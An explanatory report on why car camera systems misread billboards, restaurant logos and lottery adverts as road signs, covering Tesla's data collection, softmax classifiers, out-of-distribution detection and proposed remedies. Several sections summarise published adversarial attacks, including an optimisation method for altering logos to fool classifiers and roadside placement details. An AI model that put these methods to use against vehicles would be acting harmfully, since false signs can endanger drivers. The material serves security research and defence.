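A person who drives a road every day knows whether it has a stop sign. Some self-driving cars get similar knowledge from detailed maps made in advance. In a talk in June 2020, Karpathy contrasted this approach, used by Waymo and others, with Tesla's. Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020) quotes him as saying that for a Tesla, "every single intersection we come up to, we see it for the first time." He said Tesla also used maps, but not ones accurate to the centimetre. He argued that building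 and updating such maps for every road would be too expensive.

Tesla's manual recommends keeping the maps up to date for better accuracy, but warns that even the latest version does not include every stop sign. The function therefore relies heavily on the cameras. An incomplete map can confirm that a stop sign exists, but a sign's absence from the map is much weaker evidence that there isn't one on the road.

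How much a sign's absence from the map should count against it depends on how complete the map is. Suppose that, judging from the cameras alone, a stop sign is 99 times as likely to be real as false, and that the map lists 90% of real stop signs. The map then omits 10% of real signs, while a picture on a billboard is never on it. If the map shows no sign, the odds that the sign is real therefore fall by a factor of ten, from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the car would still have good reason to stop. If the map listed 99% of real signs, the odds would fall to about even.

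Even then, it might be right to brake. If *p* is the probability that the sign is real, braking is the better choice when

p × cost of missing a real sign > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If missing a sign is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 1%. These numbers are only illustrations, and Tesla has not published how it makes the decision, but the calculation helps explain why a manufacturer might tolerate some needless stops. Business Insider likewise calls it arguably safer for Teslas to recognise too many stop signs than too few. However, a needless stop that is only a nuisance on an empty road could cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

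### Collecting rare examples from customers' cars

Weedman expected more training to solve his problem. In a February 2020 talk at a machine-learning conference, Karpathy had already described how Tesla dealt with unusual stop signs. His main example was stop signs behind leaves and branches. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises the method.

Tesla's engineers first noticed that the boxes the software drew around partly hidden stop signs flickered on and off. They used the images they already had of such signs to train a model to find more. Tesla sent this model to customers' cars, which sent back tens of thousands of similar images. The engineers trained the main system on these images and added the improved version to the car's software, which at the time combined 48 neural networks.

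Hidden signs were one of many difficult types. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer vision tools, summarised Karpathy's June talk, and its summary also lists signs in unusual mountings, signs that do not require the car to stop and signs that apply only at certain times. Tesla therefore knew in 2020 that a car should not always stop when it detects a stop sign.

The same method should work for false signs, except that the engineers would collect pictures of stop signs on billboards and label them as something the car should ignore. The main system could then learn what distinguishes them from real signs, such as the edge of the billboard or the giant police officer. Restaurant logos should be easier, because they look much the same at every branch, while a stop sign on a billboard can be any size and in any setting.

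Finding enough examples is the hard part, and Karpathy compared it to looking for a needle in a haystack. Suppose that one stop sign image in 100,000 shows a billboard, and that the search model finds 90% of these but also wrongly selects 1% of all other images. It would select about 1,000 ordinary images for every 0.9 billboards, so somebody would have to look through more than 1,000 images to find each useful one. Electrek reports that only a few dozen people at Tesla worked on the neural networks, while the team that labelled images was "huge".

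By 2021, Tesla had written 221 triggers by hand, each of which makes cars save a certain type of scene, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. People labelled the images with help from radar data and from neural networks too slow to run in a car. Tesla also ran new models in "ghost mode", where they made predictions without controlling the car, and used the results to adjust the triggers.

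The method is usually used on errors that somebody has already noticed, because an engineer has to know what to look for before writing a trigger or training a search model. With the hidden stop signs, the flickering boxes were a visible symptom. A clear picture on a billboard probably causes no flicker, since the system can detect it with high confidence in every frame. Tesla might have had no hint of a problem until a driver complained.

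Ghost mode could in principle reveal some errors earlier. If a new model would stop at a place where hundreds of drivers continue without slowing down, the model is probably wrong. Dynamically Typed's description doesn't make clear whether Tesla made this comparison for stop signs. The comparison would work best on busy roads, and it would miss a billboard that went up after the test.

Retraining can also create new errors. Jalopnik was concerned that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign with a billboard behind it. From some angles the two look alike, and missing the real one is far more dangerous than stopping for the picture. To prevent this, Tesla would also need to collect examples of real signs in front of billboards, and test the new version on both. Jalopnik suggested adding a machine-readable code to real signs instead. That would help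 with pictures and logos, but road authorities would have to replace or modify every sign, and until they had finished, a car could not ignore a sign just because it had no code.

### One reported fix out of three

Only the Burger King error has a reported fix. Business Insider wrote in July 2021 that Tesla had solved it in a later software update, but gave neither a version number nor a source. Teslarati had predicted in June 2020 that a fix would not take long. Other owners did not reproduce the error during the promotion, but this is weak evidence of a fix because most of them may not have tried. A fix for this one logo would also be little evidence of how the system handles other round red signs.

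There is no report of a fix for the Tenkaippin logo or Weedman's billboard. Ordinary software updates may have corrected both errors without an announcement, or the billboard's owner may have changed the poster. Someone would have to drive a current car past the same objects to find out.

Related errors continued after the Burger King video. In October 2020, a Model 3 owner posted a video of the car mistaking red text on a petrol station's flag for a red traffic light, which Schrader describes in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*. Business Insider's 2021 article also mentions a Tesla that took a low, yellow moon for a yellow traffic light, and another that reacted to traffic lights on the back of a lorry. These errors involve lights rather than signs, but they show why fixing one object at a time is slow, because each new object can look like a traffic signal in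 its own way.

### Prices and other advertised numbers

None of the three cases involves a number. There is little evidence from ordinary driving that cars misread prices or discounts in adverts, though it seems natural that a car which reads a lorry's disc as a speed limit would do so.

The most direct claim is in *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. It says that early cars with ISA read stickers on trailers, adverts on billboards and signs for other roads, and that the systems have gradually improved. It does not name a car, a place or an advert, or say whether the adverts contained a price, a picture of a speed sign or some other number. Reading a picture of a speed sign would be the same problem as Weedman's billboard, while reading a price would mean that the system had accepted a number without a proper sign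 around it.

Honda's Japanese manual provides some indirect support. Its warning about signboards and banners applies to speed limits as well as no-entry signs, and Honda says the displayed limit may be higher or lower than the real one. But Honda may have listed the risk without having seen it happen.

Some adverts are more likely than others to be mistaken for road signs. In Europe, a speed limit sign is a red ring around a black number, so a round red badge with "30" on it for a 30% discount is a closer match than a petrol price with a decimal point. In the US, a price board is roughly the same shape as a speed limit sign, but a system that checks for the words "SPEED LIMIT" should reject it.

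Neither Auto.cz nor the coverage of the three cases identifies a car that read an advertised price as a speed limit in normal traffic. In one detailed example, a system read the numbers on a lottery advert as 30 and 50 km/h, but researchers staged it. A photo showing both the advert and the car's display would be good initial evidence of an unstaged case. Yukiesu's photo from the Tenkaippin car park provided that kind of evidence for the no-entry warning.

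## Why a sign classifier gives a logo a road-sign label

Many sign classifiers have no label for "not a sign", so they give even a restaurant logo a road-sign label. Researchers call these models closed-set classifiers. A logo is an out-of-distribution input for a model trained only on road signs, which means the training data contained no images of that kind.

Carmakers rarely publish how their classifiers handle such images, so the best evidence comes from research systems.

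### No option for "not a sign"

A classifier calculates a score for each sign type on its list. The scores can be any numbers, so most classifiers use a formula called softmax to turn them into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score for sign type *i*, and pᵢ is the confidence score. Suppose a classifier has labels for only three sign types (stop, no entry and a limit of 30) and receives a picture of a restaurant logo. It calculates scores of 2.0 for stop, 0.5 for no entry and 0.1 for the limit. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14. Dividing each by the total gives 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the classifier labels the logo a stop sign with a confidence of 0.73.

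The three results always add up to 1, which leaves no share for "not a sign". The formula also ignores how high the scores are overall. If the logo looked so unlike a sign that all three scores were 10 lower (−8.0, −9.5 and −9.9), the results would still be 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The 0.73 therefore means only that "stop" fits better than the other two types, not that it fits well.

The simplest remedy is a rejection threshold. If the system ignores every answer with a probability below 0.9, it rejects the logo. To pass, the logo's stop score would have to rise from 2.0 to about 3.2 while the other scores stayed the same. With 43 sign types, the top score must be about 5.9 higher than the others to pass, if the others are all equal.

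A threshold also rejects some real signs. The off-centre 80 sign in the motorway example from 2008 got no score above 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.9, a car relying on the camera alone would have no limit to show until it got a better view.

### Tests with ordinary logos and blank signs

*Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) tested what a closed-set classifier does with logos. The researchers, from Princeton and Purdue universities, published the full version as *DARTS* (2018). They built their own recognition system and did not test a production car. Their detector searched for circles, so it also found round objects that were not signs. It passed each object it found to the classifier as a 32 by 32 pixel image.

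The classifier was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of 51,839 images covering 43 sign types. Adding altered copies expanded the 39,209 training images to 86,000, or 2,000 for each type. The classifier correctly labelled 98.5% of the benchmark's validation images.

The classifier labelled one ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, which was too low, so the system discarded the result. The researchers then made 100 versions of each logo they examined, randomly changing the perspective, brightness and size. The label changed from version to version, and the average confidence was low. Real signs kept the correct label, with a confidence close to 1.

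Sitawarin and colleagues also drew plain orange, white and blue discs with no symbol. The classifier gave them road-sign labels with high confidence, but the labels changed with the angle and brightness. A confidence threshold alone would therefore accept many of these discs, but a check that the label stays the same would reject them. The researchers suggested using either or both checks, with the threshold close to 1.

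| Object | Confidence | Label from frame to frame | Passes a threshold of 0.9? | Passes a consistency check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real sign | close to 1 | stays the same | yes | yes |
| Ordinary logo | low on average | changes | usually not | no |
| Blank disc | high | changes | often | no |
| Logo altered to resemble a sign to the classifier | about 0.95 to 1.0 | often the chosen sign | usually | often |

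The evidence on ordinary logos is thin because the collection contained only seven. A logo with low average confidence can also score high in single frames. If the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9 in one frame out of 20, a car that records 60 frames as it approaches the logo will produce three false readings above the threshold on average. The consistency check helps here unless the errors all give the same label.

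In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) combined both checks in a recogniser for a small in-car computer. It stores the last five classifications of each object and "locks" the most common label only if it occurs often enough and its average confidence is high enough. On video, the method raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over classifying each frame separately.

Most of that gain probably comes from steadier readings of real signs. Until the system locks a label, it outputs the most common one, even at low confidence. So an ordinary logo could still appear on the display as a road sign, unless the display shows only locked labels.

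### Altering a logo until it passes

Both checks rely on the classifier being unsure about logos. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that somebody who knows the classifier can remove this uncertainty. They chose a target sign for each logo and had a program search for a change *δ* to the logo's colours that minimised

c × average of F + max(size of δ, L)

with

F = max(highest score of any other sign − score of the target sign, −K)

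The program averaged F over many copies of the altered logo, each with a random perspective, brightness and size, so that the change would still work when a moving camera filmed it. F falls as the target sign's lead grows, until the lead reaches K. The second term keeps the change small enough that people are unlikely to notice it. Shrinking the change below the size L brings no further benefit, because a very faint change could disappear in printing. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

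The researchers set K to 100 in their main settings. A lead of only 10 over the 42 other types gives a confidence above 0.998, so in a digital image the program can beat a threshold of 0.99 almost as easily as one of 0.9. The classifier had labelled the original logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and after the program altered it, the classifier labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

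The researchers made 20 altered versions of each of the seven logos, each version targeting a different sign. The classifier gave 120 of these 140 images the target label. When the researchers added random changes in perspective, brightness and size, the success rate fell from 86% to 65%.

For the blank discs, *DARTS* set no limit on how visible the program's changes could be, but confined them to a given outline, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". A person would see coloured graffiti on a disc. Fooling the classifier this way was harder, and the paper reports success for 29% of the 180 images, or 19% with the random changes.

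The researchers road-tested two altered logos and two altered discs that had done well in computer tests. They printed each 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide and fixed it to a pole, 2 metres above the ground. They drove towards it at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. The system processed one frame in five, or six per second, so each approach gave it at most about 34 images.

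The altered discs received the target label in 96.5% of the frames in which the system detected them, and the altered logos in 52.5%. *Rogue Signs* has similar figures, 95.2% and 56.6%. Its abstract reports a success rate of over 95%, which is true of the discs but not of the logos. The researchers suspected that the logos did worse because their target sign was more difficult.

The rise from 29% on the computer to 96.5% on the road comes mainly from selection. An attacker needs only one design that works and can discard the rest, so the road figure is a reasonable estimate of what a careful attacker could achieve against this system, but not of how often a random altered disc would work.

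The classifier gave the altered logos the target label in only about half the frames, but a majority vote across frames could still pick that label if the remaining frames are spread over several others. Confidence averaged 0.95 in the successful frames, so many of them would probably pass a threshold of 0.9.

An attacker does not always need access to the exact classifier. The researchers showed the same road videos to a second network that had a different design but was trained on the same German images. The best altered disc still succeeded in 97.7% of frames and the best altered logo in 32.7%. They did not test a classifier that also had different training images, as a carmaker's would.

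They also retrained the first network on altered pictures of genuine signs, a common defence. In computer tests, altered signs then succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Altered logos, which the network had never seen in training, succeeded 11.4% of the time, down from 86%. The network's average confidence in the successful logos also fell to 0.81, so rejecting labels with confidence below 0.9 would stop some of those too. However, retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 98.5% to 96.4%.

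*DARTS* also describes an attack that does not depend on the closed set. The researchers put a print behind a sheet of tiny lenses so that it showed different pictures at different viewing heights. The system read one of these prints as a speed limit of 60 with the camera at 1.5 metres, and as a ban on overtaking with the camera at 0.8 metres. Both readings were correct for what the camera saw, so no threshold could reject them. The demonstration took place indoors from 1.9 metres away. On a road, the driver and the camera would have to stay at suitable angles throughout the approach.

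### What the training images leave out

The German benchmark consists of images cropped around road signs. It has no logos, adverts or lorry discs, and no label for them. During training, the classifier only has to tell 43 sign types apart. It might learn that a red surface with white marks is "stop" rather than "30", because that is enough to distinguish those two types. Nothing in the training penalises it for labelling a red restaurant logo "stop" too.

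This design was sensible for a contest about naming signs, but it assumes that an earlier step has removed everything that isn't a sign. A classifier built this way can give a round logo a road-sign label if it gets its images from a detector that accepts any circle.

Other collections contain whole street scenes, which also show a model what surrounds a sign. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) compares the main ones. The German detection benchmark has 900 scenes with 852 signs. The Chinese collection TT100K has 100,000 images, of which only 10,000 contain signs. The other 90,000 could be valuable because any sign a detector finds in them should be a false positive.

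However, TT100K has labels for only certain types of sign. If an image counted as empty contains a real sign of another type, a model trained on it learns to ignore that sign.

*Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020) describes a detector trained on drawings of signs pasted onto 58,078 ordinary photographs. The researchers first removed every photograph labelled as containing a car, bus, truck, traffic light, stop sign or certain other objects. This should keep most unlabelled real signs out of the backgrounds, but it also removes the backs of lorries and many of the streets where adverts hang. The researchers tested the detector only on images that contained signs, so the test could not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a street without any.

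Ertler and colleagues work at Mapillary, the street-photo service whose software mislabelled Maryland route markers. Their collection has 52,453 fully labelled images from around the world and 313 sign types. It also has an "other-sign" class for real road signs outside those types, such as direction signs and highway shields. That label would be correct for a Maryland route marker but not for a ramen shop's logo, so the class doesn't solve the logo problem.

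The collection's "dummy" label is more relevant. The people who labelled the images could give it to an object that looked like a sign but wasn't one, such as a car sticker or a reflection. A lorry's speed disc would fit this description well.

### Training on the mistakes

In hard-negative training, engineers label the look-alikes that a trained model mistook for signs as "not a sign" and train the model again. These examples are more useful than random patches of sky or road, which the model already rejects.

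In the earlier example, this adds a fourth option, "not a sign". If the retrained classifier scores the logo 4.0 on that option and leaves the other scores at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the exponentials add up to 64.7. "Not a sign" then gets 0.84, and "stop" drops from 0.73 to 0.11.

Ertler and colleagues trained their classifier on image regions chosen by their own detector, including regions that turned out to be background. Each training step used 384 images of signs and 128 of background. The classifier also had a separate output that scored whether the region was a sign at all, so this score did not compete with the scores for the 313 sign types.

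The best version scored 83.4 out of 100 for finding and naming signs, on a measure that counts both missed signs and false detections. The score does not separate errors involving adverts from other errors, but the researchers name adverts, banners and billboards as objects easily confused with signs.

The recogniser from Mishra and colleagues has an "advertisement" label. If an object with this label is very small in the image, the system changes the label to "unknown", on the reasoning that small adverts are probably roadside clutter. This rule only applies to objects the classifier has already labelled as adverts, so it cannot correct a logo labelled "speed limit 30".

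All these labels are weak because "not a sign" has no typical appearance. Stop signs all look roughly the same, while the counter-examples include burgers, clocks, wheels and adverts that don't exist yet. Retraining on 1,000 logos should make the model better at rejecting those logos and similar ones. It gives much less assurance that the model will reject a new design, and the altered logos of Sitawarin and colleagues show that small changes of colour can be enough to get a logo classified as a sign.

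### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise images unlike the training data without having an example of every possible object. The detector gives each image an outlier score, and the system rejects images that score above a set value. The simplest version is the rejection threshold on softmax confidence, where low confidence means a high outlier score.

Another version uses the scores before softmax, so that it keeps the information softmax discards. Its outlier score is

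−log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

For the logo with scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, this gives −2.3. For a second image whose scores are all 10 lower, it gives 7.7, so the system can detect that the second image fits none of the types, even though the softmax results are identical for both.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) compared several such methods on the German benchmark. Each method's threshold was set to sort 95% of one group correctly, either signs or outliers, and its error rate was the share of the other group it sorted wrongly. Softmax confidence alone had an error rate of 3.0% and the version without softmax had 3.6%, but the results varied too much between training runs to show a real difference. Combining several networks lowered the error rate to 0.9%.

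Kirchheim and Ortmeier then added human-readable rules, such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Separate networks identify the sign type, colour and shape, and an image that breaks a rule gets a higher outlier score. Breaking the shape rule for stop signs, for example, adds about 4.9. The rules were almost useless alone, with an error rate of 94%, but they reduced the error of the combined networks to 0.5%. Adding another network, trained to separate signs from a large collection of unrelated small images, reduced it to 0.13%.

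The difference between 3% and 0.13% would matter in a car. If a detector sends the classifier one object per second that is not a sign, accepting 3% of them would produce 108 false signs an hour before any tracking, compared with about five at 0.13%.

These rates would probably be worse for adverts, because few of the outliers in the test look like road signs. They were rooms, landscapes, plants, animals, everyday objects and random noise. The test also used still images, and video is harder. Mishra and colleagues found that the detection performance of three existing recognisers fell by 20 to 30 percentage points when they were tested on continuous video instead of selected images.

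The rules also depend on the networks being independent. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let the networks for type, colour and shape share most of their calculations, which would save computing power in a car, the error rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. That was slightly worse than combining the networks without any rules, probably because networks with shared calculations make the same mistake at the same time. If the type network labels a round logo a stop sign, the shape network also labels it an octagon, so the labels break no rule.

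The cases from public roads would test the rules differently. A Burger King sign labelled "stop" breaks the shape rule if the image is sharp enough to show that the sign is round. Tenkaippin's logo breaks no such rule, because it is a red disc like the no-entry sign. A speed disc on a lorry is round like a real speed-limit sign, so only its colours could distinguish it. The stop sign on the school-bus billboard had the right shape and colour, and it may look exactly like the training images once the detector has cropped it out of the scene.

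For pictures like that one, the missing information is outside the crop. Mishra and colleagues enlarge the region around each detected object before classifying it, to include part of the background and the mounting. A wider crop could show the post behind a real sign, or the poster around a false one. The classifier can use this difference only if its training images include both.

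## Lottery numbers in an advert read as 30 and 50 km/h

People can tell from the surrounding poster that a number belongs to an advert, but a commercial driver assistance device failed to do so in a test by researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. For *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) fixed a printed lottery advert to the back of a car and followed it in a second car fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO. The device read one of the lottery numbers as a 30 km/h speed limit and another as a 50 km/h limit.

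The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on with a camera on the windscreen and a small display in front of the driver. It warns of collisions and lane departures and shows road signs, but it cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The study appeared as a preprint and, according to the university's entry for *BAdvertisement* (2022), as a peer-reviewed paper at a security workshop in Genoa. The study appears to be the most direct published test of whether a car can mistake an advertised number for a speed limit.

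### One number altered, the other left alone

The researchers chose a lottery advert because its winning numbers looked much like speed limit signs. The middle number was 35, but the device does not recognise 35 km/h signs, so they changed it to 30, which the device does recognise. They printed the advert and attached it to a car to imitate a poster on the back of a bus. A second car, a Renault Captur, followed the first around a closed car park.

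In one run the device displayed a limit of 30, and in the other a limit of 50. Nassi and colleagues present both as results of an attack in which an intruder breaks into a printing house's computer and alters an advert before it goes to print. Only the 30 fits that description, because the 50 was already in the original advert. An ordinary print could have produced the same reading of 50, so that result is more relevant to everyday driving, although the paper discusses it less.

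In both runs the device correctly read the digits 30 and 50, as a person would, but mistook them for speed limits. Weedman's Tesla made a similar mistake when it treated an accurate picture of a stop sign as an instruction. The altered logos of Sitawarin and colleagues worked differently, by making the classifier give a picture the wrong label.

An advert can easily contain a number that matches a speed limit by chance. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 1 to 49, about half of all draws include at least one of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, all of which are speed limits somewhere. If cars often read such numbers as limits, drivers should have noticed by now. The lack of photographs may mean that the right size, shape and distance rarely occur together.

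The same group had earlier tested how large and how close a sign must be for this device to detect it. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, presented at a workshop in 2021, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues projected signs of different sizes and drove towards them. The device did not detect signs less than 16 centimetres across, and it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. A car following a bus at 50 km/h with a two-second gap is 28 metres behind, so the device might not read a number of that size until the bus slowed for a stop. It would probably read a larger number from further away.

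### Which numbers the device accepted

In the same projector experiments, the researchers tried 21 numbers, most of which are not speed limits anywhere. The device displayed a limit for six of them.

| Projected number | Limit on the display |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 and 190 | 110 |
| 0 to 4, 6 to 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170 and 200 | none |

The researchers concluded that the device classifies incorrect limits as similar ones instead of ignoring them. Their results support this for only five numbers. The device ignored 15 others, so it had some way of rejecting a number, unlike a pure closed-set classifier.

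All five wrong readings begin with the same digit as the projected number. The device read 69 as 60 although 70 is closer, which suggests that the software compared how the signs looked and not their values. It is still hard to predict which numbers in an advert would pass, because the device accepted 71 as 70 but not 43 as 40 or the lottery's 35 as 30. It also read 88 as 80, so a number like the one on Maryland's Route 88 marker could get past a check for multiples of five.

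### Wrong colours and a sign on a tree

Before the lottery test, Nassi and colleagues checked whether the device would recognise signs in the wrong colours. On a closed road, they projected signs onto a white screen from 2.5 metres away and drove towards the screen at about 25 km/h. The device first recognised the signs in their true colours, then recognised every sign in colours that no real road sign has.

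The projector study from 2021 reports the same result, including for a speed limit sign in black and white. The researchers also put a speed limit in seven wrong outlines, including a triangle, a rectangle, a star and an arrow, and the device detected none of them.

These two results probably explain why the device read the lottery advert as speed limits. Lottery adverts usually show the winning numbers on balls, and this device accepted a number in a circle of any colour as a speed limit sign. A round yellow badge offering 30% off would therefore match as closely as a red one.

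It is unclear whether the software ignored colour or the camera recorded too little of it. A software update could fix only the first problem. The researchers also claim that many modern detectors ignore colour. Their example is a detector that recognised a faint sign made by slightly reducing the green in a grey background, but one example cannot establish how common the weakness is.

To test context, the researchers projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at the same speed. The device accepted these signs too, so it did not require a metal plate or a post. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device ignores context, but this is broader than the tree test supports, because the test did not vary other kinds of context, such as the sign's position relative to the lane or whether the limit is plausible for the road.

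In the projector study, researchers used a drone over a city road with a 30 km/h limit to project a 90 km/h sign onto a building, and the device displayed 90. A map listing 30 for that road would have made 90 an unlikely reading, so the device probably did not compare the sign with a map, or gave the map little weight.

There is no success rate over repeated drives for the colour test, the tree test or the lottery test. The only experiment with many repetitions used projected signs at different times of day, with 20 drives for each hour. The device recognised the projected signs at all hours, but more often in the evening and at night. That pattern should not apply to a printed advert, because a projection is clearer in the dark, while a poster needs daylight or headlights to be visible.

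### A false warning and a car that slows down

Nassi and colleagues write that such adverts could make cars slow to below the real limit or speed up beyond it. They add that an advert on a bus could cause congestion, because every driver assistance system nearby would slow its car to the false limit. Their experiment did not test any of this, because the 630 PRO can only inform the driver, who controlled the car throughout.

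A real car would slow down only if its camera made the same mistake, its map data didn't override the false limit, and the driver had switched on a cruise control that adopts new limits automatically, like Ford's. On a road with one lane in each direction, one car slowing to 30 km/h would hold up everyone behind it, so some congestion is possible. It is not known how many cars would react.

The 50 km/h reading could make a car accelerate only if the real limit was lower and the car's cruise control automatically sped up to match higher detected limits. On a road with a limit above 50 km/h, it would slow the car. The paper's table of possible attacks also includes sudden braking, but links this to stop signs, no-entry signs and obstacles, none of which were in the lottery advert.

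The car park also made the task easy, because both cars were moving slowly and the following car had time to get close to the advert. On a road, the number would travel with the vehicle ahead, like the speed disc on a lorry, so a system that tracks motion might reject it. The researchers did not report a test at normal road speeds.

### Mobileye's response to the earlier tests

Mobileye does not appear to have responded publicly to the lottery study, but its executives did respond to the projector experiments. The group had described these experiments in an earlier paper, *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), and had sent the findings to Mobileye and Tesla.

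Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, the university's repost of an Ars Technica report, describes a conference call in which the company's executives did not accept that the drone demonstration was "spoofing". They reserved that term for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. In their view, the system had detected an image of a road sign and correctly accepted it. They also said this level of recognition would be good enough for partly automated cars, which could use other inputs such as GPS to catch a false sign.

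The researchers gave Threatpost a similar account for its article *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. They said the company had found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest".

The executives had a reasonable point about the drone, because a driver would easily notice a speed limit projected onto a building. But a driver looking at the altered lottery advert would see only lottery numbers, so it seems to meet Mobileye's own definition of spoofing. The 50 km/h reading occurred without any attack.

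A driving system could use GPS and a map to detect a false reading of 90 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, but a false reading of 30 is plausible on many city streets where the real limit is 50, especially near roadworks.

### Later tests on production cars

Nobody appears to have repeated the lottery test, with the same device or a newer one, but researchers have since tested related attacks on production cars. The study by Wang and colleagues, which found that many cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, also tested whether altering signs could hide them from four car models. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers on these attacks.

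This might seem to suggest that laboratory results say little about real cars, but Wang and colleagues explain why false signs are a different case. To hide a sign from a car that remembers signs, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. A false sign only has to work once. If the chance of a false reading is *p* at each of *n* independent moments, the chance of at least one is

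1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has a 5% chance of misreading an advert at each of 20 moments, the chance that it does so at least once is 64%. The chance of hiding a real sign from it at all 20 moments, with the same 5% chance at each, is practically zero. Successive camera images are not fully independent, so the real difference would be smaller, but a car that misreads an advert only occasionally could still display a false limit.

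In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like road signs to recognition software. On cars from two leading brands, the patterns succeeded 97% of the time. In a driving simulation, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run.

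These results are stronger evidence than the lottery test because they come from production cars and include success rates. They also suggest the problem isn't limited to one older add-on. But the researchers designed the patterns to fool recognition software, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often cars misread ordinary adverts.

Ma and colleagues also showed the patterns to people, and 68% of participants recognised the images from an earlier method as road signs, although those images should have looked harmless. Nassi and colleagues call their change to the lottery advert unobservable to humans, but they report no test with people. They are probably right about drivers, who have no reason to know the winning numbers, but somebody checking a ticket might well notice a 30 in place of a 35.

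Developers can also look for this error in simulation. *3CSim* (2024), a study of difficult scenes for driving simulators, lists a pedestrian in a stop-sign T-shirt, a billboard with the words "Yield - to Fun" and an advert containing a stop sign.

### Codes that cars can check

Nassi and colleagues suggested four remedies but tested none of them. The first, which *MobilBye* called the most effective, is to put a QR code on every real road sign. The code would contain the sign's type and coordinates, and a digital signature that only the road authority can create but any car can check. The car would verify the signature and compare the coordinates with its own position. It would ignore signs without a valid code, so it would ignore both lottery numbers.

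The coordinates stop a valid code from working if someone copies it and puts it up in another town. The researchers concede that GPS spoofing could defeat this check. An attacker who transmits false satellite signals can make the car miscalculate its position, and it may then accept a code that belongs elsewhere. This weakness matters for deliberate attacks but not for accidental readings such as the 50, because an advert would never carry a valid code by chance.

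Reading distance is likely to be a more common problem. A QR code that holds a short message and a modern digital signature needs about 37 rows of small squares, and a camera needs roughly two pixels per square to read it. If a sign is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, as in the example from Lazar and colleagues, a code as wide as the sign becomes readable at about 27 metres, a distance a car at 100 km/h covers in one second. A code that size would also cover the number that human drivers need to read.

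Infrared codes avoid the second problem because they can cover the whole sign without being visible to people. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, analysed codes that remain readable when part of the sign is dirty or damaged. If a code has *n* symbols, of which *k* would be enough to carry the message, the two valid codes that are most alike can differ in at most

d = n − k + 1

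places. Some codes reach this maximum, and a car can then correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 wrong symbols, rounded down. With 15 symbols and a message of five, *d* is 11, so the car can still read the sign correctly with any five symbols damaged.

People cannot see when somebody has tampered with an invisible code, so an attacker can change it much more than an ordinary sign, perhaps enough to turn one valid code into another. Sayin and colleagues propose that the car count the symbols it had to correct and use that number to decide whether to report possible tampering. The decision is partly random, which makes it harder for an attacker who knows the rule to avoid being reported by staying just below a threshold.

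Trials have already put coded signs on public roads. 3M (2017) announced a project with Michigan's transport department to equip roadworks on Interstate 75 with machine-readable signs and short-range radio. Claims Journal's *Southeast Michigan Leads in Smart Road Technology* (2017) reported that test cars there could read roadside bar codes about lane closures. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Testing of new technology for traffic signs shows great promise* describes a demonstration of sign codes invisible to people.

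3M, which makes material for road signs, notes in a separate paper that a new type of sign must still be legible to drivers at night, at an angle and in rain or fog. The codes in these trials gave cars extra information, so they were useful even if only some signs had them. Using codes to reject adverts would require one on every road sign.

### Depth, shared databases and radio

The second proposal is to use sensors that measure depth, such as lidar. Nassi and colleagues argue that a camera cannot distinguish a flat picture of a sign from a real three-dimensional one. But real signs are nearly flat too, so the useful difference is in what surrounds them. Lidar can show that a roadside sign ends at its edge, while the surface around a lottery number continues across the poster. A car that rejected every number on a larger surface would also reject real speed limits on big information boards,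 so it would need to recognise those boards.

The researchers concede that someone could defeat depth sensing by putting up a counterfeit sign made of metal, but human drivers would probably obey that sign too. Depth sensing therefore looks like a better remedy for adverts than this objection suggests, at least for cars that have the sensor. The 630 PRO has only a camera.

Their third proposal is a shared database in which cars report the position and content of the signs they pass. *MobilBye* names the navigation app Waze as one service that could do this. A car would then accept a sign only if others had reported it at the same place. The researchers concede that the database would need a constant internet connection and that false reports or GPS spoofing could corrupt it.

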